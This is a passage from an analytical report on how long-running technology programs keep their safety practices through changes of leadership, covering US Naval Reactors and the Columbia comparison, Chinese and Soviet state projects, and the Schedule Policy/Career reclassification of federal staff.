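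The radiation figures are more informative because the program measures them every year. Total exposure among workers and crews in 2025 was about 2 percent of the 1966 peak, although the Navy had 17 percent more nuclear ships. Nobody has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that the fleet and its bases have released less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity a year near shore since 1971, which is less than the natural radioactivity in the seawater one submarine displaces. *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026) also gives a low rate of ordinary workplace injuries at the program's laboratories and training sites, with 0.73 recordable cases per 200,000 hours worked in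 2025, against 2.6 for US industry in 2024.

### The Columbia comparison

The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003 after foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. In *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organization as much as the foam. Managers had come to treat past success as proof of safety, and engineers' doubts did not reach the people making decisions. NASA's safety offices got much of their money from the programs they were supposed to check.

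The Columbia board used Naval Reactors as one of three examples of organizations that managed high risk well. NASA had begun its own comparison with the Navy in August 2002, before the Columbia accident. NASA (2003) found that engineers at Naval Reactors could reach the director quickly, and that critical decisions required agreement from the program manager and every relevant technical manager. If nobody disagreed with a proposal, managers were expected to look for objections themselves. The program was already teaching its staff about the 1986 Challenger accident when the Columbia board asked NASA to learn from the Navy.

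Naval Reactors had no separate safety office because it treated safety as part of every engineer's job. According to Spaceflight Now, the board wanted NASA to have an independent safety organization, as well as a technical authority that controlled specifications and any exceptions to them. Technical managers at Naval Reactors could already block a decision, but NASA's safety staff often lacked the power or money to do so. Closing NASA's safety offices and making everyone responsible for safety would have copied the Navy's structure without that power.

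Some of the praise came from people close to the program. The Naval Reactors Historical Association's *2003 Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* says the board's executive secretary worked at Naval Reactors headquarters from 1969 to 2002, and lists five more people from the program on the board's support team. The Navy also helped verify NASA's description of its practices. The findings were therefore not a fully independent audit, though this does not make them wrong. Bowman, then the director, was more cautious. According to the Naval Reactors Historical Association, he told Congress that he was not qualified to suggest changes at NASA but thought his testimony might be useful.

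### Failures and limited outside review

USS Thresher sank on April 10, 1963, during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. A Navy court of inquiry concluded that a seawater pipe in the engine room had probably failed, and that the spray had disrupted electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. The submarine then lacked the power to drive itself to the surface. Ice probably blocked the compressed air that should have emptied its ballast tanks. Some later analysts doubt that flooding started the sequence.

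The Navy does not count this as a reactor accident, and samples taken near the wreck as late as 1998 showed no sign of leaking fuel. The suspected pipe was outside Rickover's area of responsibility. But the reactor shutdown helped doom the submarine, since stopping a reactor can endanger the crew even when it protects the fuel, and Rickover's program later introduced a faster restart procedure. The Navy created a separate program, SUBSAFE, to certify hulls and seawater systems. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) described SUBSAFE to Congress after the Columbia accident. The Navy has lost one nuclear submarine since creating SUBSAFE, USS Scorpion in 1968, for reasons that remain uncertain.

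The training system has failed too. In 2014 the Navy discovered that sailors at its Charleston training site, many of them experienced operators working as instructors, had been sharing answers to a qualification exam. It moved to expel at least 34 of them and said the cheating had gone on for at least seven years. A sailor who was offered the answers reported it, as Rickover's rules required. But the program's many inspections had failed to detect cheating in the part of the system that was supposed to teach integrity.

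Outsiders have limited means of finding such problems. The designs are secret, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial reactors, does not license the Navy's. The outside reviews of radiation controls that Mueller, Caskey and Bradford describe were both favorable, but they date from 1983 and 1991. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2003), a federal oversight body, praised the program's commitment to protecting the public, but relied on the program's own reports and the joint studies with NASA. According to the Board, when the National Nuclear Security Administration reviewed its organization for lessons from Columbia, it left out Naval Reactors because of that office's strong reputation. The Naval Reactors Historical Association's *2025 NNPP Annual Report (Gray Book)* notes that the program published no general overview from 2021 to 2024.

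A dispute over veterans' claims shows the difficulty of relying on the program's own figures. In 2025 the Department of Veterans Affairs granted 128 claims for radiation injury connected with naval reactors, 75 percent more than in the program's whole history before 2023. The Navy has left new claims out of its published table since 2023. It discloses the 2025 total in a note, but readers who look only at the table would not see the increase. The Navy considers all 128 claims unjustified, and it may be right on medical grounds, since 89 percent of them involved lifetime doses below 1 rem.

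The nuclear fleet has had delays and high costs despite good reactor safety. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2026) found that attack submarines had lost more than 15,000 operating days in ten years to maintenance delays and idle time, at an estimated cost of $3.4 billion. Most of the responsibility for ship maintenance lies outside Naval Reactors, but some of its own facilities date from the late 1940s, and it faces about $7 billion in cleanup liabilities. In April 2026, Houston was still assessing the remaining cost of a spent fuel plant in Idaho. GAO's *Environmental Liabilities* (2026) predicted that a partnership with another Energy Department office would save billions on the cleanup.

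### Why it lasted

The order and the laws that preserved it did not exist during the program's first 34 years, so they cannot explain that period or have created the habits they now protect. They probably mattered most in 1982, when the Navy could have divided the director's job or given it to an officer without nuclear experience. Since then, they have kept the director's technical qualifications and authority from depending on each new administration.

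Culture explains more of the daily safety practice, but the Columbia board's history of NASA shows that culture can weaken. In the 1960s NASA was widely thought to have excellent safety engineering. Budget cuts, schedule pressure and the transfer of work to contractors eroded it. Naval Reactors has been better at passing on its habits, partly because it controls training, promotes from within and has kept the same few main contractors for long periods.

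The Navy is also a customer that cannot easily leave. All US submarines and aircraft carriers now use nuclear power, so closing the program would leave the Navy's most important ships without support. The Clinch River reactor never had a comparable customer. The Navy's dependence explains much of why Naval Reactors survives but not why it is safe, since the Soviet Navy also had a lasting need for reactors and suffered several fatal reactor accidents. A president or Congress can also delay new ships without closing the program. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Next-Generation Attack Submarine (SSN[X]) Program* (2025), budget limits led the Navy to postpone buying its next type of attack submarine from 2035 to 2040.

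Mature technology is part of the explanation, since engineers can base new rules on decades of results from similar reactors. But the program began before anyone had built a shipboard reactor, and by 2003 it had developed 27 different plant designs. The program's size explains less. Its small headquarters makes it easier for bad news to reach the director, but the laboratories employ about 8,000 people and the six nuclear shipyards about 70,000.

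The program has bipartisan support, partly because of its safety record. The White House budget office once gave it the highest rating and cited its clear purpose, in an assessment titled *National Nuclear Security Administration*. But Kasdin and McCann found that such ratings did not seem to affect whether programs ended. Members of Congress have had stronger reasons to support this one, including shipyard jobs and national defense. The program has had no serious reactor accident to test that support.

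Most likely, the Navy's need kept the program going, Rickover used the time to build the safety culture, and the law helped his successors maintain that culture. Another government project could copy the legal structure in a single statute. It could also place inspectors who report to the director at contractors' sites, require technical managers to agree to critical decisions, and give staff the power to stop work. These measures would cost little compared with a large technology program, but the project's leaders would have to accept that some decisions would take longer.

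The program's indispensable customer and its founder's 34-year tenure would be much harder to copy. A new project, including one in AI, would also have to write its first safety rules with little operating experience. Rickover had the same problem and partly addressed it by building full-size reactor plants on land and running them before he sent a crew to sea.

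## Long-term technology programs in one-party states

Leaders of a one-party state do not have to win competitive elections, so they may be able to support a project for longer than an elected government could. The argument is that such leaders expect to stay in power longer, accept sacrifices now for benefits decades later, and give the people doing the work steadier support. China's crewed space program, which kept one plan under three leaders, supports this argument, but the Soviet Moon program and several Chinese cancellations count against it.

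### Time horizons and promises

*Authoritarian Environmentalism Undermined?* (Eaton and Kostka, 2014) describes the environmental version of this argument, in which elected politicians weigh a long-term policy against the votes they will lose over it, while authoritarian leaders are better protected from public pressure. The economist Mancur Olson made a related argument by comparing rulers to bandits. A roving bandit takes everything and leaves, while a stationary bandit takes only part of people's income so that they keep producing more to tax.

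The argument depends on how long a ruler expects to last. Suppose a project pays off in 20 years and a leader values only benefits that arrive while still in power. With a 5 percent risk of losing power each year, the leader has about a one-in-three chance of seeing the benefits. With a 15 percent risk, the chance is tiny:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.04

An insecure dictator may therefore plan less far ahead than an elected party that expects to return to office.

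Leaders who stay in power can also break their promises. Congress held up Obama's cancellation of Constellation for more than a year, but a leader whom no legislature or court can stop may cancel a program immediately. Succession struggles add to the risk. Mao Zedong approved a crewed spacecraft, Shuguang, around 1970. The program lost support after the defense minister, Lin Biao, died fleeing the country in 1971, and the government soon ended it, partly for lack of money.

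Officials whose careers depend on pleasing superiors also have reason to hide problems. In 1983 Soviet engineers found that inserting the control rods of a Chernobyl-type reactor could briefly raise its power. The operators at Chernobyl did not know this when they tried to shut down their reactor in April 1986. Secrecy can also prolong failing projects, because few people outside a project have both the information and the independence to challenge it.

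### China's crewed space program

In September 1992 the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group that leads the Chinese Communist Party, approved a three-step space plan. China would put people in orbit, then learn to dock spacecraft and run a small laboratory, and finally build a permanent station.

| Year | Milestone | Party leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Approval | Jiang Zemin |
| 1999 | First uncrewed test of the Shenzhou spacecraft | Jiang Zemin |
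| 2003 | First astronaut in orbit | Hu Jintao |
| 2011 | First small laboratory and first docking | Hu Jintao |
| 2021 | First module of the permanent station | Xi Jinping |
| 2022 | Station complete | Xi Jinping |

China finished the station about two years later than planned. In the same three decades, US presidents changed NASA's destination beyond Earth orbit three times, but the United States kept its space station going throughout, so China's record is less exceptional than it looks next to the Moon programs alone. China changed leaders in an orderly way in 2002 and 2012, and the Soviet Union and the United States had already shown that each step was possible.

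China now aims to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030. According to *China aims for manned moon landing before 2030* (Fan and Li, 2026), one Long March-10 rocket will send a lander to lunar orbit and another will send a crew of three, two of whom will go down to the surface. China Daily's *From Earth orbit to deep space* (2026) reported that workers were building the launch facilities in Hainan province.

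*China steadily advances lunar exploration endeavors* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, describes the program's status on November 24. The new crew capsule and a smaller version of the rocket were about to undergo joint exercises at the launch site, followed by a test flight of the Long March-10. The lander had not yet flown. The 2030 date is therefore still uncertain. China set that date under Xi, so the landing goal has not yet been through a change of leader.

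### The gas-cooled reactor

China's high-temperature gas reactor uses helium to carry heat away from fuel sealed inside graphite balls. The fuel can withstand much higher temperatures than ordinary reactor fuel, and the reactor can supply hot steam to factories. West Germany developed the design but closed its demonstration plant in 1989. Researchers at Tsinghua University continued the work and started up a small test reactor in 2000.

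According to the World Nuclear Association's *Shidao Bay 1*, construction of a demonstration plant in Shandong province began in December 2012. The reactor first sustained a chain reaction in September 2021 and entered commercial operation in December 2023, about six years later than planned. Its net output is 150 megawatts, a quarter less than its design output of 200. China's steady support through those delays allowed the engineers to finish the plant, but this does not show that it was worth its cost.

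A 660-megawatt successor is part of the Xuwei plant in Jiangsu province, where Power Magazine reports that workers began pouring concrete for the first unit in January 2026. The plant's main purpose is to supply steam to a petrochemical complex, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Two conventional reactors of 1,208 megawatts each will provide most of its capacity:

660 ÷ (660 + 2 × 1,208) ≈ 0.21

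So after more than 25 years of reactor operation, the government is expanding the technology but still relies mainly on conventional reactors.

### Cancelled contracts and the Y-10

In 1978 Mao's successor, Hua Guofeng, announced a ten-year plan with 120 large projects, many of which needed imported factories. Deng Xiaoping and his allies then gained control of the party and cut investment. In early 1981 the government suspended or cancelled contracts for steel and petrochemical plants, including the second stage of the Baoshan steelworks near Shanghai. The contracts with Japanese companies alone were worth more than $1 billion.

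Hua's loss of power made the reversal easier, but China could not have afforded the whole plan under any leader. It was short of foreign currency and had just run two large budget deficits. Some projects survived after Japan offered loans. Baoshan's first stage began production in 1985, and the second followed in 1991.

The Y-10, a four-engine airliner similar to the Boeing 707, continued for several years after its political supporters lost power. Engineers in Shanghai began it in 1970 with backing from radical Shanghai politicians, whom Mao's successors arrested in 1976. It first flew in September 1980, but the government stopped funding it within a few years. The national airline did not want an aircraft with old, inefficient engines, and Shanghai arranged to assemble American airliners instead. China's next large airliner, the C919, did not enter service until 2023.

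### A collider that missed the five-year plan

Chinese physicists proposed the Circular Electron–Positron Collider in September 2012, two months after CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs boson. The machine would produce large numbers of Higgs bosons in a circular tunnel 100 kilometers long. Cheng (2016) reported in *Exclusion of particle collider in Five-Year Plan 'not fatal'* that the government left the project out of a development plan in 2016, after the team had asked for 800 million yuan.

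The collider is also missing from the plan for 2026 to 2030, according to CERN Courier's *CEPC matures, but approval is on hold* (2025). The Chinese Academy of Sciences, which oversees the physicists' institute, did not support sending the proposal to the government. Lou (2026), *CEPC规划及与CERN-FCC合作态势*, a presentation by one of the project's leaders, estimates the collider's cost at 38 billion yuan, compared with 120 billion for the similar machine that CERN wants to build.

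Poor scientific quality does not seem to have been the obstacle. *The Eleventh Meeting of the CEPC-SppC International Advisory Committee*, by the project's international advisers Biagini, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), notes that a panel advising the academy had given the proposal a "stellar evaluation." The advisers were not neutral about the project, but the panel's evaluation is separate evidence. Fabiola Gianotti, then CERN's director-general, said the academy had chosen a smaller, lower-energy collider, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

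The collider was refused before digging began, so this was not a reversal like the cancellation of the Texas collider. Xi led the party at both refusals, so a change of leader doesn't explain them. The physicists plan to try again in 2030 unless CERN's machine is approved first, in which case they hope to join it. A five-year plan can give steady support to the projects it includes, but those it leaves out may have to wait years for another chance.

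### The Soviet Moon program

The Soviet government formally approved a crewed Moon landing only in August 1964, three years after Kennedy set the American goal. It also divided the work among rival design bureaus, state organizations that each had a powerful chief designer. Sergei Korolev's bureau was to land a cosmonaut using a giant rocket, the N1. Vladimir Chelomei's was to send a crew around the Moon without landing. Chelomei had the support of Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, and employed Khrushchev's son.

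The leading engine designer, Valentin Glushko, had quarreled with Korolev over propellants and would not build the engines Korolev wanted. Korolev turned to a bureau that had specialized in aircraft engines. It could not supply large rocket engines in time, so the N1's first stage needed 30 smaller ones.

Khrushchev's fall changed who worked on the Soviet lunar program more than it changed the program's goal. Chelomei lost his protector when party leaders removed Khrushchev in October 1964, and within about a year the government had given Korolev's bureau the spacecraft for the flight around the Moon, while keeping Chelomei's rocket. The landing program continued.

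Korolev died in 1966, and his deputy, Vasily Mishin, took over. To save time and money, the engineers never fired the N1's complete first stage on the ground. All four launches, from 1969 to 1972, failed. In May 1974 the government replaced Mishin with Glushko, who stopped work on the N1 although two more rockets were nearly ready. Leonid Brezhnev had led the country for almost ten years by then, so a change of national leader did not cause the cancellation. Repeated failure, the American landings and the old rivalry among designers are better explanations.

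Officials ordered the hardware destroyed, but the engine bureau secretly kept dozens of engines. An American company bought some of them in the 1990s, and refurbished versions launched cargo toward the International Space Station in 2013 and 2014.

### When Chinese local leaders leave

National leaders in China may stay for a decade or more, but local leaders move often. The party rotates them partly to stop them from putting local interests ahead of Beijing's. *Local Political Chief Turnover and Economic Growth* (Li, Li and Wu) covers party secretaries, the top local officials, in 283 cities from 1983 to 2012. The secretaries stayed for 3.7 years on average, less than one US presidential term, and only about a quarter completed the official five-year term.

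Li and colleagues compared each city's growth in years with and without a new party secretary, allowing for differences between cities and for national trends. Economic growth was 0.35 percentage points lower in the year of a change, and investment growth was 1.4 points lower. The published version, *Local political chief turnover and economic growth* (2020), reports a 0.48-point reduction in economic growth. The effect disappeared when the new secretary had already worked with the mayor, which suggests that unfamiliarity caused much of it. The working paper found no direct evidence that new secretaries changed policy.

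Later research found such changes. Shen, Wu and Wu (2022), in *City‐chief turnover and place‐based policy change*, identified the districts that city leaders favored by where cities supplied industrial land from 2007 to 2017. New leaders typically dropped some of their predecessors' choices at once and introduced their own about a year later. *Disrupted Development*, a study of 319,276 industrial sites, links frequent changes of this kind to lower productivity, especially when cities created industrial zones that did not last. However, the changes improved officials' chances of promotion.

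A policy's spread to other places also depends on the person who started it. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) traced 115,679 policies through 3.7 million government documents and reports. When the local leader who introduced a policy left, its spread slowed by 41.6 percent and never recovered. When a central government minister left, the number of places adopting that minister's policies fell by 22.9 percent. A policy that stops spreading may still continue where it began, so these figures do not measure cancellation.

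Turnover does not always reduce construction. *Political cycles of infrastructure investment*, which covers 283 cities from 2002 to 2016, finds that infrastructure investment grew faster on average in cities that changed leaders more often. This is compatible with the other results, because officials with little time in office have reason to start visible projects of their own. Eaton and Kostka report that leaders of the coal city of Datong stayed an average of 2.9 years before 2008 and did little to prepare the city for the end of its coal.

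At the national level, reversals of AI policy appear to be rare. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) used a trained classifier to compare pairs of Chinese AI policy documents from 1980 to 2024. Under Xi it found 1,147 expansions, 86 restrictions and 18 outright reversals. It found no reversals under Hu, but only 46 expansions and restrictions. At the rate under Xi, fewer than one reversal would have been likely:

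46 × 18 ÷ (1,147 + 86) ≈ 0.7

The absence of reversals under Hu is therefore weak evidence that his government was steadier.

### Comparing projects when failures are hidden

*Does infrastructure investment lead to economic growth or economic fragility?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2016) compared transport projects in China and in rich democracies. It covered 95 Chinese road and rail projects and 806 projects in democracies, according to IREI, a property investment publisher. The University of Oxford reported that the Chinese projects took an average of 4.3 years to build, compared with 6.9 years in the democracies. The average Chinese cost overrun was 30.6 percent, in line with the rest of the world, according to CSIS's *Too Much of a Good Thing*. Costs exceeded benefits for more than half of the Chinese projects.

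China therefore built faster, but this comparison cannot show whether it abandons fewer projects. The Thomas Jefferson Institute, an American policy group, points out that all 95 Chinese projects were complete and were funded by the World Bank or the Asian Development Bank. The sample could not have included a road that the government gave up halfway. These projects may also have been better run than most because the banks supervised them.

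Failures in closed states are generally harder to count. The Soviet government denied until 1989 that it had tried to land a cosmonaut on the Moon. Even for a current Chinese reactor, the World Nuclear Association's *Xin'an HTR PM 600 1* estimates the start of construction from satellite data. Ordinary policies are better documented. The database that Luo and colleagues used includes 229,323 documents that the government later voided, though secret projects would probably not appear in it.

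The space program and the gas reactor are examples selected for their success. Both grew out of a national research program that Deng approved in 1986. That program also funded research on generating electricity by passing hot gas from burning coal through a magnetic field, but this research never led to a commercial plant. A fair estimate of continuity would require following every project approved that year.

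### Keeping a program and keeping its safety rules

China's space program seems to have kept some of its safety practices as well as its goals. It flew Shenzhou four times without a crew before sending an astronaut in 2003. In David (2026), *China Presses Forward on Human Moon Landing Before 2030*, a senior designer says the program still tries to fly each kind of crewed mission uncrewed first. In November 2025, after finding a cracked window in a docked spacecraft, managers delayed a crew's return and brought the astronauts home in another one. That decision is better evidence than a stated principle because managers had to change their plans publicly.

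High-speed rail shows that a program can continue while its safety rules change. Liu Zhijun, the railways minister from 2003, expanded the network quickly and ran trains at up to 350 kilometers an hour. The party removed him in February 2011 over corruption. His successor kept building but lowered the top speed to 300 kilometers an hour starting July 1, citing safety among other reasons. On July 23, two trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people.

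The lower limit could not have prevented the crash, because the moving train was traveling at only about 100 kilometers an hour. Lightning had damaged signaling equipment, which then failed to show that a train was stopped ahead. Government investigators found serious design flaws in the equipment and said the ministry had approved it without proper checks. After years of steady support, the railway still had no reliable way of testing its signals, and the minister was replaced too late for the change to expose the fault. The ministry both ran the trains and regulated their safety until 2013, when the government abolished it and gave the two jobs to separate organizations. In 2017 trains between Beijing and Shanghai returned to 350 kilometers an hour.

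## Political appointees, career staff and Schedule F

A program can keep its name, legal basis and budget but lose its strategy when the people running it change. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation kept its money and legal mandate after 1981, but Reagan's appointees did little to carry out that mandate.

A safety strategy is especially easy to change through personnel decisions because much of it depends on individual judgment. Suppose a project's rules forbid a test until an independent reviewer approves it. A director who finds the rule inconvenient can appoint a more agreeable reviewer, move the reviewer's staff to other work, or leave the post empty and let a deputy approve the test. The written rule and the budget stay the same, so outsiders might not notice until something goes wrong.

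### Appointees and vacancies

A US administration fills about 4,000 jobs with political appointees, officials it chooses who normally leave with it. About 1,300 of them need Senate confirmation. The federal civilian workforce has more than two million people, so there are at least 500 employees for every appointee. Appointees typically stay in a post for two to three years. At two and a half years each, a 20-year project would have eight leaders:

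20 ÷ 2.5 = 8

Naval Reactors has had eight directors since 1948.

When a Senate-confirmed post is empty, an acting official can usually fill it for 210 days, or 300 at the start of an administration, and for longer once the president has nominated someone. Acting officials have most of the job's legal powers, but long commitments are harder to make because staff and contractors know the acting official may soon leave.

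Vacancies can do more damage on a board because it may lose its quorum. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, so it could not make final decisions in cases that employees or agencies asked it to review.

However, a vacant post does not always slow change. NASA had only acting administrators for most of 2025, the year it lost more than a fifth of its civil servants.

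### From Schedule F to Schedule Policy/Career

Most career employees who have completed a trial period can appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Federal law makes an exception for jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character." Presidents had mainly used that exception for political appointees, but in October 2020 Trump created Schedule F to apply it to career staff as well. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) covers most of what followed.

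| Date | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Trump creates Schedule F by executive order | Few agencies act before he leaves office |
| January 2021 | Biden revokes the order | Schedule F ends before any staff move into it |
| 2024 | Biden's personnel office issues a rule | Staff can appeal if an agency reclassifies them against their will |
| January 2025 | Trump restores the order and renames the category Schedule Policy/Career | Agencies begin listing positions |
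| February 2026 | Trump's personnel office issues its final rule | The 2024 appeal right ends |
| June 2026 | Trump signs an order naming the positions | About 8,000 employees lose protections |

Under the Office of Personnel Management's final rule (OPM, 2026), which took effect on March 9, reclassified positions remain career jobs that agencies fill on a nonpartisan basis, but agencies can dismiss the people in them at will, without the usual procedures or appeals. The president, not OPM, decides which positions to move. This may make the decisions harder to challenge, because courts do not treat the president as an agency under the main law on federal rulemaking.

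Agencies had suggested about 50,000 positions, roughly 2 percent of the federal workforce, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule*. The June 3 order covered far fewer people, but still about two for every political appointee. An official estimated that 97 percent of the jobs were at or above GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale (Bogardus 2026, *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers*).

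Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, counted more than 4,800 positions in the order, some of them held by several people. Most of the common titles were managerial, but the list also included epidemiologists and physicians at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The share varied widely between agencies. The White House budget office had 137 positions on the list and a staff of 518, while the Department of Agriculture had 81 and more than 74,000 employees.

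The administration will probably move more positions into Schedule P/C. In June a senior official told reporters that no further transfers were being prepared. By August, however, the State Department was looking for more jobs to convert (Heckman 2026, *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*). Other agencies had begun advertising Schedule P/C jobs (Wagner 2026, *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions*). Bednar suspects that the administration began with senior staff because courts were more likely to accept those transfers.

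### The court cases

As of the latest docket entries, from October and November 2026, no judge had ruled on whether Schedule Policy/Career is lawful in the three main lawsuits against it. In one, the government asked the judge in August to dismiss the case, and both sides had finished their written arguments by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management*. The plaintiffs argue that Trump exceeded the powers Congress gave him and took away employees' protections without due process.

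The administration has also dismissed some career staff on the broader theory that Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president executive power, allows this whatever the civil service laws say. In October, Judge Jesse Furman rejected this argument, writing that it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system," according to Wagner's *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law* (2026). In December, another judge allowed a dismissed immigration judge to pursue a similar challenge, according to Wagner's *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge* (2026).

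A federal appeals court agreed in June to hear one of these cases, *Jackler v. Merit Systems Protection Board*, with all its judges instead of the usual three. Candela (2026), in *Career Civil Servants Are Being Fired for Any Reason or No Reason*, calls it perhaps the most important case for federal employees since 1883, when Congress first required merit hiring. If the government's theory prevailed, a president could dismiss protected staff without reclassifying them, and so might not need Schedule Policy/Career.

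A later president could withdraw the June order as quickly as Biden withdrew the first one. The Congressional Research Service says a law would probably last longer, and its options for Congress include banning such transfers or writing the new category into law.

### Political direction and honest advice

Supporters argue that voters elect a president to change policy, and that career staff who obstruct lawful decisions frustrate that choice. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, said employees could hold any political views as long as they carried out lawful orders. *OPM's Final "Schedule Policy/Career" Rule is Published*, from the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, also argues that career staff should be accountable to the elected president. A safety strategy can also depend on staff carrying out orders, since a president who wanted a more cautious program would need its staff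 to slow down.

The administration also says it is too hard to dismiss people. The White House's June order, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, cites surveys in which barely two-fifths of federal supervisors thought they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter thought they could remove a seriously poor performer. Those figures are a good argument for faster dismissal procedures throughout the government, but they provide little evidence about whether senior policy staff resist orders. As evidence of resistance, the White House cited a poll in which most senior officials said they would ignore a lawful Trump order they considered bad policy, though Global Government Forum's *Thousands of US federal employees moved to new employment terms* (2026) notes that the White House did not identify the poll.

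Opponents expect the government to lose expertise. In their lawsuit, groups represented by Democracy Forward (2026) argue that presidents rely on experienced career staff to carry out their agendas. Opponents also fear that staff will stop giving unwelcome advice. Everett Kelley, who leads the largest federal employees' union, said workers who once felt safe reporting waste and mismanagement would now fear for their jobs. In US states that have made public employees dismissible at will, productivity results were mixed and reports of favoritism increased, according to good-government groups cited by Global Government Forum.

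Kupor says the change does not weaken whistleblower protections, and the rule requires agencies to adopt their own policies against retaliation. But Defense One (2026) reports that complaints from these employees now go to their own agency's lawyers instead of the independent Office of Special Counsel. An employee who accuses an agency's leaders of hiding a safety problem would therefore depend on lawyers who work for those leaders.

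The loss of candor is probably the stronger objection for a dangerous technology, but job security does not guarantee candor. NASA's engineers had civil service protection in 2003, yet their doubts about Columbia went unheard.

### What happens when staff change, and when they stay

Career managers appear to run programs somewhat better than political appointees do. Lewis, who also studied agency terminations, compared the two groups using their programs' scores under the George W. Bush administration's Program Assessment Rating Tool. *Agencies run by career execs get better management grades*, a 2005 Government Executive article on an early version of the work, reported that the data included 245 bureau chiefs and that the appointees got "systematically lower management grades." The main reasons were that career managers had more experience in their bureau and stayed longer. The appointees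 tended to have more education and private-sector experience, but in the published version, *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, these were not associated with better scores.

Gallo and Lewis later examined 1,016 program scores. A 2013 policy brief from CSDI, a Vanderbilt University research center, reports that programs run by appointees chosen for campaign or party work scored lower than those run by career managers or other appointees. This does not prove that the appointees caused the lower scores, because presidents may send appointees to programs that are already in trouble. The White House also designed the ratings, but it was Republican and had little reason to make its own appointees look bad.

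A Brazilian study gives better evidence of cause. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco compared towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. Chance plays a large part in such close results, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. After a change of party, town-run schools had many more new head teachers and teachers, and their pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. Scores in schools the towns did not run stayed about the same, which suggests that the staff changes, and not some wider disruption, caused the decline. The effect is small, and Brazilian mayors have far more influence over school staff than a US president has over most engineers.

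In the United States, experienced career staff sometimes leave after an election without being dismissed. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis studied the careers of millions of federal employees from 1988 to 2011. They found that senior career staff left at higher rates after presidential elections, particularly at the start of a term and in agencies whose outlook differed from the new president's. A new agency head may therefore arrive just as the people who know the program best are leaving.

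Keeping staff who disagree with the president has a cost too. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2021), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, matched federal personnel records with voter registrations. They compared the same procurement officers' work under presidents of their own party and of the other party. When the parties differed, cost overruns were on average 8 percent higher than the mean overrun. This is less than it may sound. If the mean overrun were 10 percent of a contract's price, it would rise to 10.8 percent:

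10 × 1.08 = 10.8

The officers chose similar contractors and types of contract under both parties, so the problem seems to arise while they supervise the work. Staff surveys suggest that lower morale is the reason. Spenkuch and colleagues also found that Democrats were the largest group of civil servants and were more overrepresented in senior jobs, which gives Republican presidents some reason to expect disagreement. But the study found no sign that career staff as a whole joined or left in step with changes in the party in power. This is compatible with Bolton and colleagues' result for senior staff, who are a small part of the workforce.

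Schedule Policy/Career might reduce the harm from political mismatch by letting presidents replace some career staff whose politics differ from theirs, but it would increase the harm from turnover. The studies measure different things, so they cannot show which harm is greater. Turnover probably does more harm in a technical program whose staff need years of training. A president may also get better work from existing staff by explaining the new goals and involving them in planning.

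### NASA's staff losses and what it takes to replace people

Most of the recent losses of federal staff did not depend on Schedule Policy/Career. NASA's roughly 4,000 departures in 2025 came before the new rule took effect. At nearly 22 percent of its civil servants, they imply an earlier workforce of about 18,000:

4,000 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 18,000

NASA relied on incentives for employees to leave, and a similar government-wide program offered about eight months' pay. Such offers tend to attract people who are close to retirement or can easily find another job, so managers have limited control over which skills they lose.

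Other agencies also lost staff in February 2025, when they dismissed about 25,000 probationary employees, most of them recent hires, including some at the National Science Foundation and the weather and oceans agency, NOAA. That September a federal judge ruled that OPM had unlawfully directed the dismissals but did not order agencies to take the workers back, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Illegally Directed Worker Firings, Judge Rules* (2025). The government appealed, and in August 2026 its lawyers were still defending the dismissals (Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*). A ruling in the workers' favor may therefore come too late to keep a team together.

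Total staff at federal science agencies fell by nearly 118,000 between September 2024 and February 2026, according to a figure Government Executive published alongside Wagner's *Trump's edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* (2026). The figure covers all employees, not only scientists.

When people leave, the knowledge most at risk is what nobody wrote down, such as why designers chose a particular safety margin, which odd readings turned out to matter, and what a contractor got wrong last time. NASA's contractors keep some of this knowledge, but the agency needs its own experts to judge the contractors' work.

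The US nuclear weapons program shows how expensive lost expertise can be. It stopped making a secret material called Fogbank around 1990 and later needed more to refurbish a warhead. By then, most of the people who had made it were gone, and few records remained. GAO reported in 2009 that the resulting problems had added $69 million to the cost and delayed the work by at least a year. Engineers eventually found that the material depended on an impurity that the new process removed. The original workers had not known this, so they could not have recorded it. A change of government did not cause this loss, but rapid staff cuts could cause similar ones.

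Filling a vacancy takes months, and replacing experience takes years. GAO itself needed an average of 103 days to hire for its most critical jobs in fiscal 2024. Naval Reactors then trains its operators for 48 weeks before they first go to sea. Suppose the people who left NASA had an average of 15 years' relevant experience, and NASA could immediately replace them all with people who had five. It would still have lost 40,000 years of experience:

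4,000 × (15 − 5) = 40,000

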